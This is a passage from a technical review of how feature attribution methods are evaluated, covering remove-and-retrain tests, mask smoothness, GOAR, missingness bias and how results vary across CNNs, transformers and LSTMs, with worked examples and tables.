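Removing a random block that covers a tenth of the image lowers accuracy more than removing randomly scattered pixels that cover seven tenths. Neither kind of removal uses any knowledge of the model. If an attribution method brought accuracy down to 30% at 90% removal, it would beat the scattered-pixel baseline by 32 points and lose to the block baseline by 25.

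Part of the gap is due to the block's position rather than its shape. Any rectangle that covers at least half of a picture includes its centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. Position can't explain much of the ten-point gap at 10% removal, because a small block can land anywhere. The networks also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, not from random ones as in the original ROAR, so the exact figures might differ with training from scratch.

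### Why the shape of a hole matters

Like the interpolation in ROAD, a retrained network can restore an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't restore the middle of a large missing region.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, measured the effect in research on self-supervised learning, where a network trains by predicting hidden parts of images. They hid the same number of square patches in different arrangements and filled the holes with a standard method that favours smooth pictures. The reconstruction scored 17.2 decibels for randomly scattered patches and 13.4 for a single block, where higher means closer to the original. Horizontal strips one patch high scored 17.0, almost the same as scattered patches, although a strip is a connected region. The difference comes from how deep the hole is. In their analysis, a hole hides all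 trace of a detail of width $s$ only if an $s \times s$ square fits inside it.

Without retraining, removing scattered pixels can lower a model's output faster than removing connected regions. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran ordinary deletion tests on ImageNet, replacing pixels with zeros or noise. Random removal at first lowered the model's output faster than removal by Grad-CAM, whose maps mark connected regions. The three attribution methods that scatter their deletions, including the plain gradient, outperformed the three that remove adjoining pixels. Removing random pixels from within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest worked better than either Grad-CAM or fully random removal, so both the location and the scatter of the removed pixels contributed to the drop in output.

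The reversal makes sense because a fixed network has never seen speckled images, while a retrained one can learn to fill in the speckles. The choice of test therefore affects whether scattered or compact maps look better, even if both are equally faithful.

### Post-processing that cannot add information

Song and colleagues turn this into a general argument against reading ROAR scores as a measure of faithfulness. Let $E$ stand for the explainer together with the model it explains, and let $A$ be the attribution map it produces for an image $X$. Now change the map with some fixed operation $k$ that uses only the map itself, such as a blur, to get $\tilde A = k(A)$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

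$$I(E; A \mid X) \ge I(E; \tilde A \mid X).$$

For a given image, the processed map is made only from the original map, so it can't contain more information about the explainer and its model than the original does. If ROAR gave higher scores for more information about the model, this kind of processing should never improve a method's score.

Post-processing can improve an attribution's ROAR score while removing its information about the model, and the paper includes a counterexample with two features. In one version of it, feature 1 equals the label, which is a fair coin flip, and feature 2 is an unrelated coin flip. The explained model uses only one of the two, with equal odds. A faithful attribution marks the feature in use, so it carries one bit of information about the model. ROAR then removes the marked feature. If this is feature 1, the retrained model can only guess and scores 50%.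 If it is feature 2, the retrained model scores 100%, so the average is 75%. If post-processing instead discards the attribution map and always marks feature 1, the result carries no information about the model, but accuracy after retraining is always 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement.

A model relying on feature 2 is right only half the time, so one could object that nobody would want to explain it. The earlier example with two copies of one feature avoids this problem, because a model that uses either copy is always right. In that example, removing two features left 75% accuracy on average with a faithful attribution, and 50% with one that split the credit between the copies. Post-processing that averages the scores of the two copies turns the faithful attribution into the split one, so the map no longer shows which copy the model uses. Blurring the map does this averaging when the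 two copies are neighbouring pixels.

The 2023 version of the paper also says that the altered image can't contain more information about the explainer after post-processing. This doesn't follow, because ROAR uses only the list of pixels above a threshold, and blurring the map first can bring out information that the threshold would have discarded. Take two models whose maps for a row of five pixels are (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 4, 4, 4). If ROAR removes one pixel, it removes the first one in both cases, so the masks are identical. Now blur the maps by giving each pixel half of its own score and a quarter of each neighbour's. The first pixel still ranks highest for the first model, but the fourth now ranks highest for the second, so the masks differ.

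The inequality does support Song and colleagues' more careful claim, in the abstract of the revised version, that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model.

A processed map also isn't necessarily worse. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually a better estimate of the temperature than any one of them. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a related case for averaging gradient scores over patches of similar pixels. They prove that averaging never increases a certain error, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it made the maps of separately trained networks more alike.

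Gong and colleagues' proof is limited because its error measure compares the averaged map of a trained network with that of an ideally trained one, so a method that always returned a blank map would have zero error. Averaging makes maps more stable, but it could do so by hiding real differences between two networks. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that someone debugging a model wants an explanation of that specific network.

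### Blurring the maps on purpose

To see how much this matters, Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to the attribution maps before running ROAR. One was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and the other was max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in the 3 × 3 square around it. Neither filter uses the image or the model. They tested the filters on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), removing 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels, with five training runs for each result.

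Blurring lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling did so in 74. The counts were similar under ROAD. The effect was largest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM showed no clear improvement, but its maps come from a coarse layer inside the network and are already smooth, so such a small filter hardly changes them.

They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. For a mask $m$ with 1 for removed pixels and 0 for the rest, its simplest form is

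$$\mathrm{TV}(m) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}| \Big).$$

Each term is 1 where a removed pixel touches a surviving one, so the sum is the length of the boundary around the holes. Removing a hundred isolated pixels gives a total variation of 400, compared with 40 if they form a 10 × 10 square.

Across attribution methods, smoother masks (those with lower total variation) had lower accuracy, and the relationship was close to linear. A straight line accounted for between 83% and 96% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.96), depending on the dataset and the share removed. One could therefore predict most of a ROAR ranking from the masks' total variation, without retraining.

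This correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness causes the drop. Objects are connected regions, so a method that finds the object will also tend to produce a smooth mask. Each line was fitted to only about ten methods. The filter experiment is better evidence because it changes a map's smoothness without adding information about the object. Total variation is also an imperfect measure of the damage. Long strips one patch high have about half the boundary of isolated patches, but Xie and Alanwar found the strips almost as easy to fill in.

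This partly explains why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well in the original benchmark, where they tended to remove whole objects. They may well have located the objects better than the other methods did, but removing everything around a high-scoring pixel would have helped them even if they hadn't.

### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that deleting pixels at all is a deeper problem. An attribution map assigns a number to every pixel, so it can be treated as a direction in the space of possible images. ROAR uses only the ranking of these numbers, and either deletes a pixel or leaves it intact.

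In their example, two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution gives the scores (1, 2, 0), which match these differences, and another gives (2, 1, 0). A classifier can tell the images apart as long as either of the first two pixels remains, so accuracy falls only after both are removed, and the two attributions get the same result. The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the images. If one axis ran along the line between the two images, accuracy would fall after removing that coordinate alone.

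GOAR removes features by shifting the image:

1. Compute the attribution $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Subtract it, scaled to a chosen strength, to get $x - v$.
3. Add a little noise and run a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. This is meant to remove visible traces of $v$ that would give away the class.
4. Retrain on the resulting images, and count every example that the retrained models have misclassified at any strength so far.

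The count is cumulative because too large a shift can push the classes past each other, and a new model can then separate them again.

Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 64 features and two classes, centred at +1 and −1 in every feature. They mixed different amounts of noise into the correct attribution. With less noise, GOAR showed a larger and faster drop, whereas ROAR and ROAD gave the same curve at every noise level.

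This is a strange test of a ranking, however, because all 64 features are equally informative. Their correct scores are therefore equal, and no order is better than another. With a variance of 0.3, one surviving feature is enough for about 97% accuracy. This redundancy should produce the flat curves seen with ROAR. GOAR does better because it tests the direction of the attribution, which is a different property from the ranking. Park and colleagues concede that deleting pixels can be acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

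They also compared the tests with known explanations taken from interpretable models such as logistic regression. On an income dataset, the size of the drop under GOAR correlated at 0.97 with how well a method's top features matched the known ones. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75, so it tended to rank worse explanations higher. On credit records, the correlations were 0.95 for GOAR and −0.63 for ROAR.

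Some of this agreement is probably built in. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, and a shift along the gradient changes the output fastest for a given distance, so both the known explanation and GOAR favour gradients. IG multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is reasonable but measures something different. Wang and Wang point out that the weight measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while weight times input measures how much the feature contributed.

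On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, every attribution method did worse than random removal under ROAR and ROAD, whereas GOAR separated the methods clearly. This result seems to depend heavily on the diffusion step. When Park and colleagues left it out, the methods again did worse than random removal, because the retrained network could recognise the pattern left by the shift.

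The diffusion step may also make the random control too easy to beat. GOAR's control is a random vector, which is noise, and diffusion models remove noise. The step should therefore undo much of a random shift and preserve more of a smooth one. If so, GOAR favours smooth maps as well, for a different reason. Park and colleagues mention the converse risk that smooth traces of $v$ may survive the projection. They also list computing time as a limitation, since projecting CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

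### When a scattered map loses to random

Scatter alone cannot explain why gradient and IG maps lose to random removal, because random pixels are scattered too. The shape of the deletions can favour the random baseline only if the map spreads them more evenly than chance does. This is possible because random removal produces some clumps. In the reconstructions by Xie and Alanwar, deliberately spread-out patches were slightly easier to fill in than random ones, by about 0.4 decibels.

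Anyone running ROAR can check from the masks whether the removed pixels are more evenly spread than chance. If a share $t$ of the pixels is removed at random, the probability that one of two neighbours is removed and the other kept is $2t(1-t)$, which is 18% at 90% removal. If a mask has a higher share of such pairs, it is more evenly spread than chance, and its shape may explain a small loss to random removal. If the share is lower, the mask is clumpier than chance, which should have helped the method, so the loss must have another explanation, such as the sign of the scores or leakage. IG's 22-point loss on Birdsnap is almost certainly too large to be explained by even spacing. Spacing is a more plausible explanation for a tie with random removal, because a scattered map can highlight the right pixels and still leave neighbours that the model can use instead.

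A large drop in accuracy can mislead in the same way. Removing the random block cut accuracy on CUB-200 to 5.33%, and it would have done so whatever the model relied on. A smooth map can lower accuracy just by making deep holes near the middle of the image.

A fairer control would resemble the map under test. For tests without retraining, Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, suggests using the same method's maps for other images, which have similar smoothness and a similar range of scores. In ROAR, this would mean shuffling the maps among the images and retraining on the result. If the shuffled maps lower accuracy as much as the correct ones, the drop isn't evidence that the method found what mattered in each image. Maps that don't depend on the model are also useful controls. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) uses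 a uniform map and an edge detector, which should score lowest, and reports that only its own evaluation method passes this test.

Shuffling has a drawback under retraining, because it also breaks the link between the shape of the mask and the class, so only the correct maps can leak the label. A faithful method could therefore still score worse than its own shuffled maps, unless the experimenter also hides which pixels were removed.

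## When is the architecture the cause?

If an attribution method fails because it doesn't suit an architecture, it should do better on a different architecture with the same data and the same test. Several studies have made this comparison and found large differences between networks. The differences also depend on the task, which makes them harder to explain.

### Two language models

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* ran Recursive ROAR on eight text datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text token by token, with an attention layer that weights the tokens. RoBERTa is a pretrained transformer. The table gives the RACU scores for IG. A score of zero means IG did no better than random masking.

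| Dataset | LSTM with attention | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) |
| SST | 37.8 (32.5 to 42.4) | 32.9 (31.4 to 34.7) |
| IMDB | 32.5 (31.5 to 33.4) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) |
| Diabetes | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) |
| Anaemia | 4.9 (3.1 to 7.6) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |
| bAbI-1 | 59.1 (51.7 to 65.9) | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) |
| bAbI-2 | 34.6 (19.8 to 48.0) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |
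| bAbI-3 | 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

*RACU in per cent for IG, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs, from* *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP**. Higher is better.*

On SNLI, IG does worse than random masking with the LSTM and very well with RoBERTa. On the third bAbI task it is the other way round. So the data fit neither the claim that IG doesn't suit recurrent networks nor the claim that it doesn't suit transformers. On the other six datasets the two models' intervals overlap or touch, and on the film reviews (SST and IMDB) IG works about equally well with both.

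The plain gradient varies more. The intervals for RoBERTa and the LSTM don't overlap on six of the eight datasets. Of those six, RoBERTa scores higher on SNLI, SST, IMDB and the anaemia records, and the LSTM scores higher on the second and third bAbI tasks.

The best method for a given model also changes with the task. With the LSTM, attention weights came first on SNLI at 36.5%, but on SST they scored 15.7% and IG came first. With RoBERTa, IG came first on SNLI, SST and IMDB and last on all three bAbI tasks. The paper therefore recommends no single method and advises testing each combination of model and task.

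Both of IG's reversals are less solid than they look from the scores. On SNLI, masking the whole first sentence lowers the LSTM's accuracy by only 11 points, and RACU is expressed as a share of that small range. If accuracy under random masking falls in a straight line, it averages 5.5 points above the floor. With a score of −13.9%, IG therefore fails to beat random masking, but its curve lies only about three quarters of a point above the random one.

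The sign problem may also have affected some scores. With the LSTM on SNLI, IG and Gradient × Input got negative scores, and they are the two methods whose definitions allow negative attribution values. The other two methods, attention weights and the length of the gradient vector, can't produce negative values, and both got positive scores. If the ranking kept the signs, strong evidence for the wrong class would have stayed in the text. This can't be the whole explanation, because IG and Gradient × Input did well on SNLI with RoBERTa.

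On the third bAbI task, RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely between training runs even before masking, so some of the networks explained with IG may not have learned the task properly. That would be a training problem rather than an architectural one. The two models also differ in more than architecture, since RoBERTa is much larger and was pretrained on a lot of text.

### A convolutional network and a transformer

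Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet with two pretrained models, a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. They retrained only the final layer on the altered images. In one test they kept the highest-scoring pixels, and in the other they removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A good ranking should give high accuracy in the first test and low accuracy in the second.

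| Ranking | ResNet-50, top kept | ResNet-50, top removed | Swin, top kept | Swin, top removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Gradient × Input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 55.90 | 53.51 |
| IG | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
| Expected gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 67.75 | 50.36 |
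| Smoothed IG | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

*Accuracy in per cent with 40% of the pixels removed, from* Cai and colleagues*. On complete images, ResNet-50 scores 76.13 and Swin 81.47.*

On ResNet-50, IG's two results are 26 points apart, and the result for random removal falls between them. On Swin they are 2.5 points apart, and removing IG's highest-ranked pixels does slightly less damage than removing random ones. Two variants of IG do better. Expected gradients replaces the single baseline image with many, and smoothed IG adds random noise to each point on the path. Smoothed IG's gap on Swin is 31 points, almost as large as its gap on ResNet-50.

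On Swin, IG stays within about three points of random at every level of the removal test, which fits Cai and colleagues' description of its curves as nearly indistinguishable from random. In the keep test, however, IG beats random by 5.8 points with 40% removed and 6.6 points with half removed, with standard deviations of around 0.1. IG's attributions on Swin are therefore still somewhat informative, though far less so than smoothed IG's.

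### Is it saturation?

Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes for IG's failure on Swin. One is saturation, in which a feature has already raised the output and increasing the feature further has almost no effect. IG was designed to solve this problem. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so Gradient × Input attributes almost none of the rise to the feature.

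How much better IG does depends on how many points it samples along its path. With $K$ equal steps, and the slope taken at the end of each step, the score for this curve is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} 5e^{-5k/K},$$

which gives 0.034 for one step, 0.58 for five, 0.90 for 25 and 0.94 for 50. One step is the same as Gradient × Input.

According to this argument, the path from the baseline to the image on Swin crosses such a long plateau that nearly all the sampled points lie on it, so IG is little better than Gradient × Input. The table is consistent with this, as the two methods are within 1.5 points of each other on Swin in both tests, whereas on ResNet-50 IG leads by 5.7 points in the keep test and 3.5 in the removal test.

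But a flat stretch should add almost nothing to the sum, because the slopes there are near zero. With enough points, the steep part of the path would still determine the scores, so the explanation is incomplete. Perhaps there were too few points. If so, the scores would not add up to the change in output, which is easy to check, and using more points would fix the problem.

The plateau may instead be flat only in the direction of the path. Individual pixels can have large positive and negative gradients there that cancel in the total, and over a long plateau these could obscure the useful part of each pixel's score. This resembles what Sarpong and Commey call shattering, where the gradients of a deep network fluctuate rapidly from one point to the next. Averaging over noisy copies of the input reduces such fluctuations, so this would also explain why smoothed IG recovers. Cai and colleagues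 report neither check and present saturation only as a possible cause.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for language models, describes a more extreme case where the whole path is flat. If a ReLU unit is inactive all the way from the baseline $(-1,-1)$ to the input $(0,0)$, every gradient along the path is zero, and so are the IG scores. The output doesn't change along that path either, so completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. The whole path can't be flat when Swin is confident about a photograph but not about the baseline image, because the output must rise somewhere between them.

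### Is it cancellation?

The other suggested cause is that features can cancel each other's effects along the path. Cai and colleagues give the example $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 2(x_1-x_2), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = -2(x_1-x_2).$$

The straight path runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the two features are equal, so both gradients are zero everywhere on it. IG gives both features a score of zero. Yet both clearly matter, since setting either one back to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. (For inputs of 0 and 1, this function is the XOR.)

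Averaging over paths that stray from the straight line doesn't solve the problem in Cai and colleagues' own example, although they say it does and that this is why smoothed IG recovers on Swin. If smoothed IG adds independent, zero-mean noise $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ to the two features, the gradient for feature 1 becomes $2(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)$, which also averages to zero. With many samples, smoothed IG gives both features the same zero as before.

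Other paths with the same endpoints don't help much. If $x_1$ rises first and $x_2$ second, their scores are 1 and −1. In the opposite order they are −1 and 1, so each feature's average is zero again. The function is symmetric in the two features, so any method that preserves this symmetry must give them equal scores. Completeness makes those scores sum to zero, so both must be zero.

Changing the baseline does help. If the baseline values $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the score of feature 1 on the straight path from one such baseline is $(1-b_1)(b_1-b_2)$. This averages to $-s^2$, and feature 2 has the same average. Expected gradients would therefore give both features a nonzero average score, while smoothed IG would not. On Swin, smoothed IG did better than expected gradients in both tests, so cancellation of this simple kind is unlikely to be the main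 cause, though more complicated interactions could behave differently.

Smoothed IG may also have benefited from the shape of its masks. Averaging over noise tends to produce smoother maps, and the blurring experiments by Song and colleagues showed that smoother maps lower accuracy more when ROAR removes their top-ranked pixels. SmoothGrad's results on Swin give some reason to suspect this effect. Removing its top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy more than removing those of any other method, yet at 40% removal, keeping them gave lower accuracy than keeping random pixels. At 90% removal, keeping SmoothGrad's top-ranked pixels gave 27.32% accuracy, compared with 9.92% for IG and 8.01% for random pixels. Connected patches may be easier for a network's frozen layers to use than scattered pixels.

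Blurring the ordinary IG maps would be a good control because it smooths the masks without changing the integration path. If blurred IG recovered as well as smoothed IG, neither saturation nor cancellation would be needed to explain the recovery.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a much broader comparison of 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and seven networks with some form of attention, including a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16), a Swin transformer, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. Standard attention compares every image patch with every other and turns the results into weights with a softmax. Linear attention uses a formula that has no softmax and takes less computation.

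Nishankar and colleagues ranked the attribution methods on each network by the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was 0.17. The study involved no retraining, and this main result is about localisation rather than faithfulness.

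A faithful map can score poorly in the Pointing Game if the network relies on the background. The bounding boxes are also large and central, so a random pixel lands inside one about 60% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so close together that their order means little. Such near-ties probably lower the average correlation, so 0.35 may understate how well large differences carry over.

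The individual failures are more informative than the average. Grad-CAM scores 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on Swin, but 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViTs. A stricter measure, the share of the map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline, shows the same pattern. Grad-CAM gets 0.58 on ResNet-50 but only 0.27 on the larger EfficientViT, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

IG's Pointing Game scores support the finding on Swin. IG gets 0.92 on ResNet-50 but 0.66 on Swin and 0.64 on ViT-B/16, both close to chance. IG therefore fails on Swin again, with a different measure from retraining and a different size of the model. But it gets 0.90 on both EfficientViTs and on MobileViT, which combines convolutions with attention, so "IG doesn't suit transformers" is too broad here as well. The cause is something that Swin and ViT-B/16 share and EfficientViT lacks.

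A method can also be unsuited to an architecture simply because it can't run on it. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, has published rules for standard softmax attention, but the software has no rules for the attention in the other six transformers. Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank because a generic substitute would not have been AttnLRP. The missing results are not evidence that AttnLRP is wrong about those six models.

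The eight networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the study doesn't separate the effects of architecture and size, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge. Grad-CAM failed on both sizes of EfficientViT, so size probably doesn't explain that failure, but two networks from one family are weak evidence about linear attention in general.

The benchmark shows that the maps change a lot from one architecture to another, but it provides little evidence about which of them are faithful. Its faithfulness correlation compares the scores of randomly chosen groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are altered. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while the results for single images had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. The methods did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$).

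### Networks that cope differently with missing input

Architectures differ in how well they cope with missing input, so the test result depends on the architecture as well as on the attribution scores.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared how the predictions of a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, changed as parts of an image were removed. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels for the ResNet. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so for ViT-S they could leave the patches out. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and drifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and jigsaw puzzle, which resemble a picture full of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was gone, most of the ResNet's wrong predictions had little to do with the picture.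 ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one.

They then tested explanations from LIME, a method that hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. For each network they compared four explanations: its own, one from a network of the same architecture with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed.

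On the ResNet, all four explanations changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the sibling network's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect. Anyone who had tried only the ResNet might have concluded that LIME was useless.

When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches removed at random, the four explanations became distinguishable, and the network's own explanation ranked first. The original failure was therefore not a fixed property of convolutional networks. It is less clear how much of the failure came from the test. LIME also hides parts of the image, so retraining may have improved the explanations as well as the test.

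Part of the transformer's advantage comes from leaving patches out of the input instead of blacking them out. ViT-S was still much more robust than the ResNet when patches were blacked out, but less robust than when they were left out.

ROAR retrains every network on images with missing pixels, which should reduce these differences but may not eliminate them. Cai and colleagues still found differences under random removal after retraining the final layer. Removing a random 10% of the pixels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 15 points and Swin's by only 9. At 80% removal the two networks were almost equally accurate, and at 90% ResNet-50 had moved ahead, with 12.98% accuracy compared with Swin's 8.01%. Which network appears more robust therefore depends on how many pixels are removed.

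Later work also casts doubt on whether this kind of robustness is a general property of transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested ViT-B/16 on medical images with blacked-out patches. In one example, hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They left the network unchanged and added a small layer that turns its outputs $z$ into $Wz + b$, fitting $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on complete ones. This removed much of the bias, which suggests that a good part of it is a systematic shift towards certain classes rather than a loss of information inside the network.

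Built-in support for missing values didn't always help either. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program, accepts missing values directly, but using this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets. Sridhar and colleagues say it is not known how the architecture and the variety in the data affect the bias.

### The best possible score

Even a perfect attribution can get different test scores on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four features:

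$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

For the input $(1,1,1,1)$, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attribution. Removing the features from largest weight to smallest lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, for an average of 0.75. The average for $f_2$ is 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but $f_2$ scores better because it relies mostly on one feature.

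Interactions between features also matter. In another pair of examples, the best possible score is 0.6 for a model that needs at least one of two features and 0.925 for a model that needs both. The first model has built-in redundancy because it can use one feature when it loses the other.

Language models show differences of this size too. On short Yelp reviews, the best achievable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, though the two models differed in their training data as well as their architecture. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score to the range possible for that model and input. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have more faithful explanations, but largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods on a given model.

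All of these scores come from deletion tests without retraining. The same problem should affect ROAR, but correcting it there would take much more computation, because finding the best and worst possible rankings means trying many orders of removal and training a separate network for each. RACU corrects for the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked, but not for the score that a perfect attribution could reach.

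An easier way to tell whether a network is too robust for the test to work is to look at how other methods do on it. On Swin, removing 40% of the pixels by smoothed IG lowered accuracy 13 points further than random removal did, so IG's flat result isn't due to the network being too robust. The same is true of the language models, where attention scored 36.5% with the LSTM on SNLI and the plain gradient scored 34.0% with RoBERTa on the third bAbI task. In all three cases, IG didn't produce a drop in accuracy even though the test could detect one.

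### A diagnosis or an excuse?

To show that an attribution method doesn't suit an architecture, researchers should identify the part of the network that causes the trouble and predict where else the method will fail and where it won't. Blaming the architecture only after a bad result, without making any other predictions, is an excuse.

The account of Grad-CAM++ by Nishankar and colleagues comes close. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location of a feature map $A$ by

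$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^3}},$$

where $Y$ is the output for the class. The formula comes from convolutional networks, in which the output is a weighted sum of the feature maps. When a softmax connects every patch to every other, the terms in the denominator can have opposite signs and nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero produces erratic weights. Plain Grad-CAM has no such division. So Grad-CAM++ should become unstable where attention spans the whole image and behave like Grad-CAM where attention is local.

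Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each map changed when they slightly altered the image, using 100 images. The median change was 0.18 for both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on Swin, and 0.15 for both on PVT-v2, another transformer with restricted attention. On ViT-B/16, which has global attention, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++. On MaxViT, which also mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

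This is good evidence, with some gaps. The explanation came after the first results, though a second implementation reproduced the pattern. The study doesn't report the denominators, which would be the most direct check. The EfficientViTs only partly fit the explanation, since the two methods have similar medians there, but Grad-CAM++ still produced some unusable maps and a few extreme values.

The same study's explanation of why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT is weaker. It attributes the failure to linear attention, which lets every location use information from the whole image, and the final feature map was flatter than Swin's. But ViT-B/16 also has global attention, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on it, so global attention alone can't cause the failure.

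A successful repair is even stronger evidence than a successful prediction. *LibraGrad* rebalances the flow of gradients in transformers by correcting only the backward pass, which computes the gradients, so the network's predictions stay the same. Gradient methods improved on all eight architectures tested, as measured by deletion, completeness and agreement with object outlines. Since the explained model hadn't changed, the improvement must come from how the methods computed their scores. The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, so the problem isn't limited to transformers.

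The gap in AttnLRP also has a proposed fix. In September 2026, Nishankar and colleagues presented HiLRP, whose rules cover the newer kinds of attention. They report that, of the methods they compared, only HiLRP remains valid on every family of networks they tested, judged by conservation and by agreement with Shapley values. HiLRP was designed to satisfy conservation, so the agreement with Shapley values is the more independent evidence.

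The explanations for IG's failure on Swin only partly meet this standard. They propose mechanisms, and smoothing the path did help, but nobody has shown that Swin has longer plateaus or more cancellation than ResNet-50, and smoother masks might account for some of the recovery. The case for blaming the architecture is even weaker for the LSTM on SNLI. If IG didn't suit LSTMs, we would expect it to fail on SST and IMDB too, but it beat every other method with the LSTM on both.

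If IG's path does turn out to go wrong on Swin, the flat result was right to cast doubt on its maps.

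## Does retraining still test the original model?

A remove-and-retrain test computes attributions for one set of weights and measures accuracy with another. In the original benchmark, for example, the IG maps explain one trained ResNet-50, but the flat accuracy was measured on new networks trained from random weights.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, notes in passing that a deletion test measures one particular model. It says ROAR instead measures a series of retrained models, and so indicates how well an attribution method finds the key features of the dataset. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues argue that although retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs, it introduces a new error, because the test no longer uses the parameters that produced the attribution.

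Their alternative leaves the weights alone and removes nothing. The tester adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, in small steps, and counts a steeper fall in accuracy as a sign of faithfulness. This favours one method from the start. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along a map $a$, the output changes by about

$$F(x+\varepsilon a) - F(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i a_i\, g_i(x),$$

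where $g_i$ is the plain gradient. Among maps of equal length, the change is largest when $a$ points along the gradient. The plain gradient duly came out best, much as it did under GOAR. A barely visible nudge also reveals little about what happens when a feature is absent. In the one-input example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, nudging $x$ at 2 changes nothing, although setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

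### What a drop implies about the explained model

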